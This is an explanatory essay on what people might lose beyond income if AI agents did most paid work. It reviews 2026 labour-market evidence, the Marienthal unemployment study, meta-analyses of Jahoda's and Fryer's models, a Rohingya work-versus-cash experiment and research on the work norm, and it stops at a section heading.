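# Human purpose and agency when AI agents do most work

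## What is being asked, and how much work AI agents do now

Most working-age adults live on what their jobs pay, and many also get a daily routine, colleagues, social standing and a sense of being useful from them. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision, can already do part of the work people are paid for and may in time do most of it. Public debate about this has largely been about money and who would support people whom nobody needs to employ. If agents did most of the work and everyone still had enough to live on, what would people still lose?

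Governments may have to decide whether jobs supply meaning as well as income long before anyone has a good answer. The economist Susskind (2023) points out in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* that the choice between a basic income (a regular cash payment with no requirement to work) and a job guarantee (a public promise of a paid job to anyone eligible who wants one) depends on this question. Cash can replace jobs if they supply only income, but a government has a reason to protect the jobs themselves if they also supply meaning that people can't get elsewhere. The survey evidence he collects can be read either way. When researchers asked adults in seventeen advanced economies what gives their lives meaning, 25% mentioned their occupation or career, which is a lot of people, but the other three quarters did not.

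### Purpose, personal agency and collective influence

"Loss of meaning" is a loose phrase that tends to cover the loss of three separate things. Purpose is a person's sense that their life has direction and that what they do matters. Personal agency is the ability to set aims and act on them, and the sense of having that ability. Collective influence is the power of people in general to steer economies, states and culture.

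A retired headteacher might have a full pension, travel when she likes, vote, and be free to move to the coast, yet be unable to think of anyone who would notice if she stayed in bed. She has lost her purpose but kept her income and her agency. A man who looks after his disabled son day and night is in nearly the opposite position. He is sure of his purpose, but he has less personal agency because he can't plan a weekend or take a course.

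Collective influence is harder to see in one person's life because people hold it jointly. When train drivers strike, ministers listen because the trains have stopped. Once trains run without drivers, the same people may have absorbing lives and complete freedom to arrange them, but they will no longer be able to stop the trains by striking.

The remedies differ too. Money could buy the carer some help and free up his weekends. It would do little for the headteacher, who already has money, and a better social life would not restore the drivers' bargaining power. For the same reason, a trial in which cash payments made people happier would not show whether those people still had any influence over their government.

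### What a job supplies besides pay

The usual terms for the non-financial side of work come from Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist who studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its mill closed in the Depression. She called income the manifest function of employment, the benefit people intend when they take or offer a job. The latent functions are five benefits that nobody sets out to produce: time structure, social contact, collective purpose, status and activity. Collective purpose is the feeling of being useful to others through a shared effort, so a solitary painter may have a strong sense of purpose but no collective purpose. Jahoda's latent deprivation model attributes the psychological harm of unemployment to losing these five benefits as well as the wage.

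Researchers who measure that harm usually report it as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose people with jobs average 7.5 on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction, people without jobs average 6.5, and the standard deviation is 2. The difference is half a standard deviation, so d is 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 0.5 means the average person with a job is more satisfied than roughly 69% of people without one, so the two groups overlap heavily even with a "medium" effect. A d of 0.5 also doesn't show that having a job causes the difference, because unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs.

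### How much work agents do in late 2026

That AI does most work is a scenario and not yet a fact. About 163.6 million Americans had a job in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and private-sector employees averaged 34.4 hours a week. (Most of the careful measurement so far comes from the United States.)

AI agents can do much more work than employers have given them. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by the economists Autor and Thompson, attributes the agents' new abilities to modern AI's capacity to learn unstated rules from examples. Older software needed a programmer to spell out every step, and people cannot spell out much of what they know how to do. AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a software engineering benchmark, in 2023 and 71.7% a year later, and the agents of late 2026 are well past that level. Jason Furman,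 who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

None of this has produced mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and for people with a bachelor's degree or more it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. These figures make the job market look somewhat better than it is. The number of people in work fell by about 120,000 over the year, while the adult population grew by 1.2 million. Unemployment fell because the labour force shrank by a million, which Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, says economists call the wrong reason. The number of adults outside the labour force rose by 2.2 million.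 "Discouraged" workers, who want a job and believe there is none for them, can explain only a small part of that rise, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only 328,000 of them.

The case that AI is already reducing work rests on jobs that were never created. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 growth path would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual number at about 31.9 million, against 33.4 million on the old path. White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers who stopped hiring, and say layoffs played little part. In industries that use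 AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though it isn't obvious which way that would bias the estimate.

### Why the cause is in dispute

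A shortfall like this is the difference between actual employment and a projected trend. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, groups the sectors differently in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, combining finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. He finds a gap of about 3 million jobs, or 8% of trend, and still 2 million after what he considers a generous discount. Both calculations assume that office employment would otherwise have kept growing at its pre-pandemic pace, which nobody can check.

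The timing also makes it hard to attribute the job losses to AI. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that by February 2026 white-collar sectors had been cutting jobs on net for three years, despite solid economic growth, and that the cuts began long before AI threatened jobs on any scale. Interest rates had risen, and firms that hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting the excess staff. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers themselves name both as possible contributors.

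Better evidence comes from comparing workers inside the same firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, after controlling for shocks to each firm, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The controls matter because higher interest rates or the aftereffects of the pandemic should also reduce employment in a firm's less exposed jobs. The decline was mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than assisting the person doing them, and it remained when technology companies were excluded. Rising interest rates do not easily explain that pattern, although a firm short of cash might still cut its junior workers first.

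The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* similarly found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release in the fifth of industry-and-state combinations most exposed to AI, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. The timing complicates the AI explanation, because hiring fell immediately, when ChatGPT could not yet do much of a junior employee's job. Some employers may have hired less in anticipation of more capable AI, and part of the drop may have had nothing to do with AI. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, similarly judges that newer research strengthens the case for AI's role in the graduate job market, but that the correction in technology hiring remains part of the explanation.

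Economists who study the whole labour market have mostly not seen an effect from AI yet. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but in July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Economists at the bank RBC argue that if machines were replacing workers in bulk, output per worker should be growing by 3% or more a year, as it did after computers and the internet spread. The latest quarterly figure they had was an annualised 0.8%.

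Workers also report little displacement when asked directly. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. The 3% would not include graduates who were never hired, because they had no job to lose.

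The most reasonable reading is that AI has reduced hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations and accounts for some unknown share of the wider white-collar gap. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, with layoffs coming later. If so, AI will first affect people who were never hired. Much of what psychologists know about joblessness concerns people who lost a job, and it may not apply well to these newcomers.

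### How far it could go

The nearest in the range of futures Autor and Thompson describe is gradual automation, whose effects depend on which tasks machines take over. Over roughly four decades, software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks and left the difficult ones. Fewer people qualified for the job, and wages rose 39% while employment fell 32%. For inventory clerks, software took over the skilled part of the work, which opened the job to more people, and wages fell 13% while employment grew 175%.

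By this reasoning, AI that writes basic code should lower junior programmers' pay and might raise their numbers. But in the payroll data so far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly by reducing headcount, with little change in pay. The framework also allows for plain loss of tasks, so this finding doesn't refute it, but it is a reason to be careful about using the clerks as a guide.

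The essay then sets out two scenarios for AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. In one, new occupations appear that nobody can picture yet. This has good precedent, since around 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. The main problem would be getting displaced workers through the transition. In the other, human labour loses all its scarcity value because machines do everything better and more cheaply. Beachfront property and social esteem would stay scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell. Labour now receives roughly 60% of value added in industrialised economies.

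Autor and Thompson see three challenges in that second world: finding a basis for purpose and social life without jobs, distributing income, and sustaining democracy when most citizens seem to be claimants rather than contributors. Asking what people lose when they still have enough to live on assumes the income problem is solved and leaves the other two. The question also applies in less extreme cases, because Autor and Thompson think democracies could reach a crisis while plenty of human work remains, if labour's share of national income fell fast enough.

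Nobody knows how likely any of this is. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour-market analyst Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 and lasting longer. He expects painful changes spread over years and probably decades. Anthropic has published three levels of possible disruption. In the headline case of *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), a fifth of American white-collar jobs disappear in four years, which would still leave most people at work.

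### Five positions

People who consider the far end of the range a real possibility disagree about what would be lost there. Those who follow Jahoda think people need employment, or something very like it, because little else provides structure, company and a sense of usefulness as dependably. Their critics think most of the harm of unemployment comes from poverty and the shame of being jobless where others work, and would disappear if those two conditions did. More hopeful writers think people could live well without paid work if they had the money and time to build other ways of living. Others worry about the jobs that remain, because an agent can take over the skill and judgement in a job, and the work can lose its meaning while the worker is still employed. Still others fear gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly and perhaps irreversibly lose collective influence as AI replaces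 them in systems that once depended on them. They think the greater danger is that people could be content but no longer have any say.

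## The view that people need employment

The case for employment doesn't depend on people enjoying their jobs. A job obliges someone to get up at a set hour, spend the day with people they didn't choose, and do something that somebody else wants enough to pay for. Anyone could in principle arrange all this without an employer, but it takes sustained initiative, and the people who have that initiative are probably the ones who would cope without a job anyway. A job also helps people without that initiative, because they turn up for the money and get the routine and the company whether or not they wanted them.

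If people need employment, no monthly payment, however generous, could fully compensate those whom AI agents had replaced. The best-known evidence for this view comes from Jahoda's study of Marienthal, where most families lost their work within a few months.

### Marienthal

Marienthal, a village about twenty miles southeast of Vienna, had grown up around a textile factory. The spinning mill closed in July 1929, the printing works in August and the bleaching plant in September, and the looms stopped the following February. Sixty men stayed on to dismantle part of the plant. By January 1932 the village had 1,486 inhabitants, and in 367 of its 478 families nobody had a job.

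In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel report what ten psychologists found in the village of Marienthal over about 120 working days. Many Marxists of the time expected mass unemployment to lead to revolution, and Clavey (2019) places the study among Austrian Marxists' debates about the future of the working class.

The team had a rule that nobody should be in the village merely to watch. Its members handed out second-hand clothes, held a free clinic on Saturdays, and taught pattern-cutting and gymnastics, which helped them get into people's homes and talk with them. They kept a file on every family, wrote down 62 life histories, asked 80 people to account for a day hour by hour, and copied figures from the library, the shops and the clubs. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) recalls that the team collected its own figures to resolve contradictory reports about what children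 took to school for lunch. On the day before the fortnightly relief payment, 19 of 38 children had dry bread or nothing, compared with two on the day after.

Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although people had whole days free to read, the library had stopped charging, and it had recently taken over a neighbouring village's books. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' rather demanding newspaper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930 despite a special price for the unemployed, while subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics and a higher price fell by 27%. The party lost a third of its members between 1927 and 1931, even though it had cut dues for the unemployed to a token amount. Almost everyone still voted, but Austrian law required them to.

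Most of the clubs that kept or gained members offered a practical benefit. The cycling club helped with insurance, and a cremation society spared families a sudden funeral bill. Denunciations of neighbours for working while on relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of those 28 were unfounded. These findings are a reason to doubt that free time would make people more active citizens.

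Late in the fieldwork, a researcher noticed that the men crossed the main street more slowly than the women, so the team hid behind a window to count people's stops and time their walking. Of 68 men walking along the street, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women. Among people who kept moving, more than half of the men walked at about two miles an hour and more than half of the women at three. Of 100 men, 88 wore no watch. On the time sheets, one man described the end of his morning as "In the meantime midday comes around," and men accounted for whole hours with errands that took five minutes.

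Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had meals to cook and children to dress, and the researchers concluded that they were unpaid rather than unemployed. They kept their sense of time. Many still said they wanted the factory back, even though they remembered doing housework late into the night after a shift. A 29-year-old said it was not only for the money, and that alone at home "one isn't really alive". Unavoidable tasks could therefore structure the day without a wage, but they did not replace the company of other people.

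The team also sorted households by how they were coping. About 23% were "unbroken", meaning they made plans and still looked for work. About 70% were "resigned", meaning they kept the home and the children in good order but had no plans or hopes. The other 7% had broken down, some into open despair and others into an apathy in which they neglected everything. These percentages are rough, because the team had detailed notes on only the hundred neediest families and estimated the rest from general acquaintance with the village. Of those hundred families, 36 had broken down. Lazarsfeld's early report gives the broken share as 39%, which is much closer to the share among the hundred families than to the estimate for the village.

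Marienthal is especially useful as evidence because all the workers lost their jobs when the factory closed, so their unemployment was not caused by existing unhappiness or poor health.

Its great weakness is that people lost their income along with their jobs. Incomes had fallen to about a quarter of normal wages. Monthly income per person (counting women and children as fractions of a man) averaged 34 schillings in the unbroken households, 30 in the resigned, 25 in the despairing and 19 in the apathetic. This roughly fits David Fryer's agency restriction model, which attributes most of the harm to lack of money. Poverty is a weaker explanation for why people stopped borrowing free books, though worry might explain it. One woman who used to know most of the library's books said that she had other problems now.

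The relief rules also kept some people idle, because a family could lose its relief if anyone in it did paid work. One man lost his for earning a little money by playing the mouth organ. Sixty people, most of them under forty, had already emigrated, so the villagers the researchers met may have been less energetic than the population when the factory closed. And some activities recovered. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929, when people were in a panic, and ten in 1930, although its manager complained that he had to force the actors to perform.

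### How Jahoda turned the village into a theory

Some fifty years later Jahoda set out a general model. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a causal chain. In this model, people have a deep-seated need for each of the five latent functions, and employment meets all five needs regularly and sufficiently because of the way it organises people. When people lose their jobs, these needs go unmet and their mental health suffers.

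Jahoda thought that most people never learn to organize their own time because institutions impose timetables on them from nursery school onwards, so a sudden surplus of time overwhelms them. She also thought that people drift into idleness unless somebody else sets them goals. Colleagues matter even to people with happy families because they widen a person's horizon beyond the home. Almost any job lets the person doing it feel part of a larger effort and earns more respect than having no job.

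Jahoda accepted that hobbies and volunteering supply some of what a job provides, but she thought they rarely supply enough of it, or regularly enough, to replace one. Her assumptions about time and goals suggest that this is because a hobby relies on a person's own initiative, which she thought most people lack without outside pressure. Choir members, for example, face less pressure to attend practice than employees face to turn up for a shift. Marienthal had clubs, a library and a large park, but the park grew wild even though almost everyone had time to look after it.

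She was prepared to follow this reasoning a long way. Christian Fleck, in his introduction to the book by Jahoda and colleagues, recounts that she went back to the village late in 1933, after an authoritarian government had begun forcing unemployed people into a labour service. She opposed nearly everything the regime did, but she defended the scheme on the grounds that only work, of whatever kind, could counter the resignation. (Austria has since tried a voluntary job guarantee in the same place.)

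Low status and empty days might instead be specific to unemployment, a condition people are ashamed of, and have little to do with simply lacking a job. Comparing workers with the unemployed can't settle this, so researchers also need to look at people who have no job and aren't looking for one, such as retirees, students and homemakers. If Jahoda was right, these people should also have less of the five benefits than people with jobs.

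### What 106 studies found

Paul and colleagues made that comparison in the first published meta-analysis of the model, which pooled 106 studies from 1980 to 2019. The studies that compared people with and without jobs had 48,414 participants in all. Those that measured how closely each benefit is associated with mental health (distress, depression, anxiety, self-esteem and life satisfaction) had 47,232. Several studies did both.

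The table gives three figures for each benefit. The gap is the difference in that benefit between employed and unemployed people, given as the effect size d with its 95% confidence interval. The correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely the benefit is associated with good mental health. The regression weight is the difference in mental health, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more of that benefit when the other five are held constant.

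| Benefit | Gap, employed minus unemployed (d) | 95% interval | Correlation with mental health | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.47 to 1.42 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Finances | 0.73 | 0.46 to 1.01 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.35 to 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

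Employed people scored higher on every measure. The gap in status is very large for this kind of research. If the scores follow bell curves, the average employed person feels more respected than about 83% of unemployed people.

The weights give a rather different ranking. Unemployed people are much less active, but activity has a weight of only 0.03, so being busy seems to add almost nothing for someone who already has structure and purpose. This is a reason to be wary of schemes that merely keep people occupied. Finances have the largest weight, contrary to Jahoda's belief that the welfare state had made money a minor part of the harm of unemployment. Paul and colleagues suspect that the hunger she saw in Marienthal led her to underestimate the milder poverty that remains in rich countries.

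Multiplying each gap by its weight gives a rough idea of how much of the difference in mental health each benefit could account for:

$$\underbrace{0.73 \times 0.20}_{\text{finances}} \approx 0.15 \qquad \underbrace{0.94 \times 0.13 + 0.59 \times 0.15 + 0.51 \times 0.03 + 0.45 \times 0.16 + 0.39 \times 0.05}_{\text{the five latent functions}} \approx 0.32$$

By this estimate, giving unemployed people the finances of the employed would remove about a third of the difference that the model explains and leave the rest. The calculation is rough, because it treats correlations as causes and mixes figures from partly different sets of studies. It still shows how the theory could be broadly right even though money is the largest single item.

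Together, people's scores on the six benefits predict 19% of the variation in their mental health. Health, temperament, family, measurement error and everything else account for the remaining 81%. Paul and colleagues consider 19% noteworthy, and for six short questionnaire scales it is, but many people could still be miserable in a job or content without one.

### Retirees, students and homemakers

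People outside the labour force had somewhat less of the five latent functions than employed people (d = 0.26), but this average combines groups that differed greatly. Fewer studies covered them, so these figures are less certain.

| Group | Gap from employed people, five latent functions combined (d) | Significant gaps on single functions | Advantage over unemployed people (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
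| Retirees | 0.70 | Social contact 1.05, activity 0.97, collective purpose 0.56, status 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Homemakers | 0.25 (not significant) | None | 0.48 |
| Students | 0.18 | Time structure 0.38, collective purpose 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Unemployed people | 0.61 | All five | – |

Of all the groups in these studies, retirees come closest to people with a secure income and no job, and their results are a problem for the view that money is enough. They were far better off financially than the unemployed (d = 0.83) and had much more status, but they had hardly more of the five functions overall and even less social contact. Age probably explains part of this, since illness and bereavement also isolate people. Having less of these functions also does not necessarily mean worse mental health, so causal studies of retirement are especially important to this argument.

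Students and homemakers are a problem for Jahoda's theory because they have no job, yet seem to miss little of what she says employment provides. Paul and colleagues reply that neither group is really independent of employment. Education prepares people for jobs and is itself like a job, with its timetables, set tasks and classmates, and many modern homemakers are on parental leave with a job to return to.

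The reply may be correct, but the theory becomes hard to refute if every group that does well counts as indirectly employed. A simpler reading is that a college can provide most of what an employer provides without paying students a wage. This would weaken the claim that people need employment, though not the claim that they need some institution that expects them to show up. Colleges may still depend on employers, however, and nobody knows how many students would attend lectures without the prospect of a job.

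### Does unemployment cause the harm?

Almost none of this evidence shows cause and effect. Paul and colleagues used data from a single point in time in each study, even where the original researchers had followed people for years. Depression could produce the figures in the first table by costing people their jobs and leaving them with empty days and few friends, even if losing the job did no harm. The influence probably runs both ways. Olesen and colleagues found, in a longitudinal study of the general population, that mental health affects later employment and that job loss affects mental health.

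The two most common sets of questionnaire scales may not measure the same thing, since status correlates with mental health at 0.44 on one and only 0.17 on the other. Studies mainly about Jahoda's model reported larger effects than studies that touched on it in passing, and Paul and colleagues found some signs that weak results had gone unpublished. All the average effects remained significant after they corrected for this.

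The participants came mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe, where most adults are expected to work and strangers ask each other what they do for a living. The studies therefore can't show whether a job would matter as much in a society where fewer adults were expected to work.

### The refugee camp experiment

An experiment that randomly gives some people a job and others the same amount of cash can address both the direction of causation and the role of money. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley et al., 2022) reports such an experiment, begun in late 2019, with 745 Rohingya refugees aged 18 to 45 in Bangladesh. The Rohingya had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, and 78% of the sample met the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire.

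The researchers divided the participants into three groups for eight weeks. The control group received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short survey. The cash group received 450 taka a week, more than twice the average participant's savings, for answering the same survey. The work group earned 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, so its income matched the cash group's.

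Their job was to walk around their part of the camp four times a day and record what fifteen neighbours were doing, by making tally marks under pictures of people praying, cooking, queuing or sitting idle. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid organisations would use the information to plan services, checked the sheets for mistakes, and could dock their pay.

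The next table shows how much each group changed relative to the control group. The first three rows use an index of seven measures of psychological and social wellbeing. The other rows are in standard deviations, and a positive number always means an improvement.

| Outcome | Work | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing index, everyone | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Wellbeing index, men | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Wellbeing index, women | 0.17 | 0.09 |
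| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Sense of control over one's life | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Memory and arithmetic | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Work improved wellbeing several times as much as the same money without work, and the effect of cash on the index was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects of work are small by the usual convention, but they compare well with alternatives such as a year of weekly counselling, which reduced depression by 0.15 standard deviations among Rohingya mothers in the same camps. Cash raised life satisfaction nearly as much as work did, however, so researchers who measured only life satisfaction might have concluded that the job made no difference.

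A wish to please the employer might explain participants' cheerful answers, but not their better scores in memory and arithmetic, which the job did not train, or their choices after the eight weeks ended. Hussam and colleagues then offered the workers one more week at various wages, including nothing. They write in their summary that 66% were willing to forgo cash and keep working unpaid. In their detailed results, about 70% would work for nothing, and 55% would do so even when they could have had 200 taka (about $2.50) for answering a brief survey instead. Nearly everyone who signed up for the extra week completed it.

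The setting limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Bangladesh bars the refugees from formal employment, military checkpoints surround the camps, and only 11% of the sample had worked at all in the previous month. The experiment therefore compared having a job with having very little to do. Marienthal's relief rules had a similar effect, so the two most vivid pieces of evidence for this view both come from places where the authorities stopped people from finding other work. People with money, freedom of movement and a choice of things to do might get much less from counting their neighbours. The job was also part-time and fairly interesting, with a kind employer, and it lasted only two months. Hussam and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against applying its figures elsewhere.

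One of their remarks does support Jahoda. The task was so simple that the refugees could have organised something like it themselves, without an employer. They had time and neighbours to do it with, and they were very bored, but they did not do it until somebody handed out the sheets and expected them back.

### Men, women and what the job supplied

Work clearly helped men more than cash did. The difference was in the same direction for women but too small to be sure of. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, described the benefits as concentrated among men, while the 2022 version calls the evidence for this only suggestive. The later wording is better because the effect of work on women did not differ significantly from its effect on men, and the final sample of 223 women and 503 men made an effect in women harder to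 detect. The women were also unusual because their husbands had allowed them to take part. Both work and cash increased the women's belief that they should have a say in household decisions.

Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that most of the features on Jahoda's list explained why the job helped. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days made no difference. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people in the cash group, and the refugees who had been most idle beforehand gained no more than the others. Doing the work did seem to matter, because workers reported lower wellbeing the longer it had been since their last shift. The researchers could not vary most features of the job separately, so these results don't rule out structure or social contact as causes.

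The clearest change was in how people ranked their own value to their families. This ranking rose among the men who worked and fell among the men who received cash. Neither change is certain on its own, but the difference between them is statistically significant. Among women, the ranking rose by about the same amount in both groups. Hussam and colleagues connect this to the expectation that a man should provide for his household, which can make unearned money feel like a loss of standing. If they are right, part of the job's benefit to these men depended on their families' expectations, and a change in those expectations might also have helped them.

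## The view that stigma and lost income do the harm

If a job helps a man partly because his family expects him to have one, that expectation causes some of the harm when he loses it. If such expectations and lack of money cause most of the harm of unemployment, AI agents could take over most work without making people miserable, as long as everyone had a secure income and nobody thought less of them for not working.

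Fryer and Stambe (2014) point out in *Neoliberal austerity and unemployment* that many wealthy people do very well without an employer to structure their days. Jahoda could answer that wealthy people can buy substitutes, such as a seat on a charity's board or membership of a sailing club. But in that case people need the latent functions rather than employment, and most jobless people lack the money to get them elsewhere.

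### Fryer's quarrel with Jahoda

The psychologist David Fryer began criticising Jahoda's theory in the 1980s. He objected above all to her picture of people as passive. Fryer thought people are planners by nature, who try to change what they dislike and decide what to do today partly by what they expect to happen later. In his agency restriction model, unemployment harms people by making it hard to plan and act in this way. They can't afford to carry out their plans, and they can't plan sensibly because they don't know how long they will be out of work.

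An unemployed joiner who may find a job next week or next year can't promise to coach a football team through the spring, and he may not have the bus fare to reach the pitch. Jahoda would say he needs somebody to structure his week, while Fryer would say he could structure it himself if he had some money and knew what to expect.

Fryer and Payne studied eleven unemployed people who were thriving. All of them had strong political, religious or personal values and filled their days with projects. The researchers had picked them because they were unusual, so the study shows only that a good life without a job is possible. Jahoda replied that these people had found her five functions in informal institutions. That is probably true, but nobody had imposed those institutions on them.

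Fryer and McKenna made a more informative comparison, between engineering workers who had been made redundant and others on a temporary layoff with a known end date. The redundant workers were as distressed as unemployed people usually are, and grew bored and inactive. Those on temporary layoff felt at least as well as similar people still at work, and used the time for jobs around the house and leisure. Both groups had lost the factory's timetable, so that loss alone can't explain the difference. Knowing the end date might explain it, as Fryer thought, but so might still having an employer, because few people look down on someone who is due back at work.

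The evidence that lost income does most of the harm is weaker. *Health effects of unemployment in Europe (2008–2011)* covers 6,200 people over several years. Their self-rated health fell by an average of 0.048 points when they became unemployed. Adjusting for changes in income did not change that figure, but adjusting for felt financial strain reduced it to 0.039, so strain accounted for about a fifth of the drop. In the refugee camp experiment, cash without work also did little for wellbeing. Fryer could reply that eight weeks of payments don't give anyone a secure future, and that a permanent income might have done more.

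It is also unclear whether people who stay unemployed for a long time remain the frustrated planners Fryer described. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports in *Long-term unemployment leads to disengagement and apathy* that people who had been jobless for a long time felt less control over their lives and tended to withdraw rather than try to regain it. Jahoda's followers could call this the passivity she expected, and Fryer's could say that planners give up when their plans keep failing. Mlynek, Muehlboeck and Steiber (2025) found reason to doubt that long unemployment leads young people into a spiral of lost motivation. Fryer did not define agency precisely in his early work, so it is hard to say what finding would count against him.

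Fryer has since moved on from the model. He and Stambe now argue that governments, employers and psychologists together create the identity of "the unemployed", and that the misery attached to it serves employers by disciplining workers and holding down wages. They see a sign of this in the similar effects researchers have reported in very different countries since the 1930s. But this similarity doesn't favour either side, because Jahoda would also expect it if people everywhere needed employment.

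### Testing both models together

Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Work*, pooled 90 sources covering 69,723 people to test Jahoda's and Fryer's models together. They looked at psychological distress and life satisfaction separately, and asked how much of the difference between employed and unemployed people the six benefits could account for. The method, called mediation analysis, splits the total difference into parts:

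$$\text{total difference} = \text{direct part} + \sum_{i} a_i b_i$$

Here $a_i$ is how much more of benefit $i$ employed people have, and $b_i$ is how strongly that benefit predicts wellbeing when the other benefits are held constant. If the direct part is too small to distinguish from zero, the benefits "fully mediate" the difference, meaning they can account for all of it.

Time structure, social contact, collective purpose, status and freedom from financial strain together accounted for the whole difference in distress. Enforced activity was the only factor that contributed nothing. Jahoda and Fryer were therefore both partly right about distress, much as the meta-analysis by Paul and colleagues suggests.

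The results for life satisfaction were different. Money was especially important, and only purpose and status also contributed. Together, the three explained only part of why people with jobs are more satisfied with their lives. The rest comes from something that neither Jahoda's list nor Fryer's covers, or that the questionnaires measure badly.

Cause and effect are as hard to separate here as in the earlier meta-analysis. Aitken and colleagues also left out retirees, students and homemakers, so they couldn't distinguish the effect of having no job from that of being unemployed.

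### The work norm

The missing reason may be the work norm, the social expectation that able adults of working age should have a job. In 2000, the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed that people's wellbeing comes partly from what they consume, including free time, and partly from living up to the norms of the social group they identify with. They called the second part identity utility. An unemployed man of fifty who believes that men his age should have a job falls short of his own standard every day, while someone who doesn't accept the norm loses little by breaking it.

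Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) saw in *Changing Identity* that this theory makes an unusual prediction about retirement. If $I$ stands for identity utility, then

$$I(\text{working age, no job}) < I(\text{working age, job}) = I(\text{retirement age, no job})$$

On this view, an employed person who retires should feel no loss of identity. A long-term unemployed person who retires should feel a gain, even though he still has no job, his free time is the same and his income barely changes. If people need the structure and company of a job, retiring should not help him.

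The researchers used a German survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1984 to 2009. They followed 2,108 people who retired from employment and 696 who retired after at least two years of unemployment. All were at least fifty and said they didn't intend to work again. On a scale from 0 to 10, the employed group's average life satisfaction went from 7.17 to 7.16, while the long-term unemployed group's rose from 6.12 to 6.47.

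The next table gives the changes after adjusting for health, income, family circumstances and job search.

| Situation before retirement | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, no earlier unemployment | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Long-term unemployed, no earlier spells | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Long-term unemployed, with earlier spells | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

A gain of about 0.3 points is small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but it is more than people gain from marrying, which the researchers put at 0.2 points in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website. They take the larger gain among men as support for their theory because they assume the norm is stronger for men. But women with earlier spells of unemployment gained as much as men, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that the sexes differ.

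### What else could explain the gain

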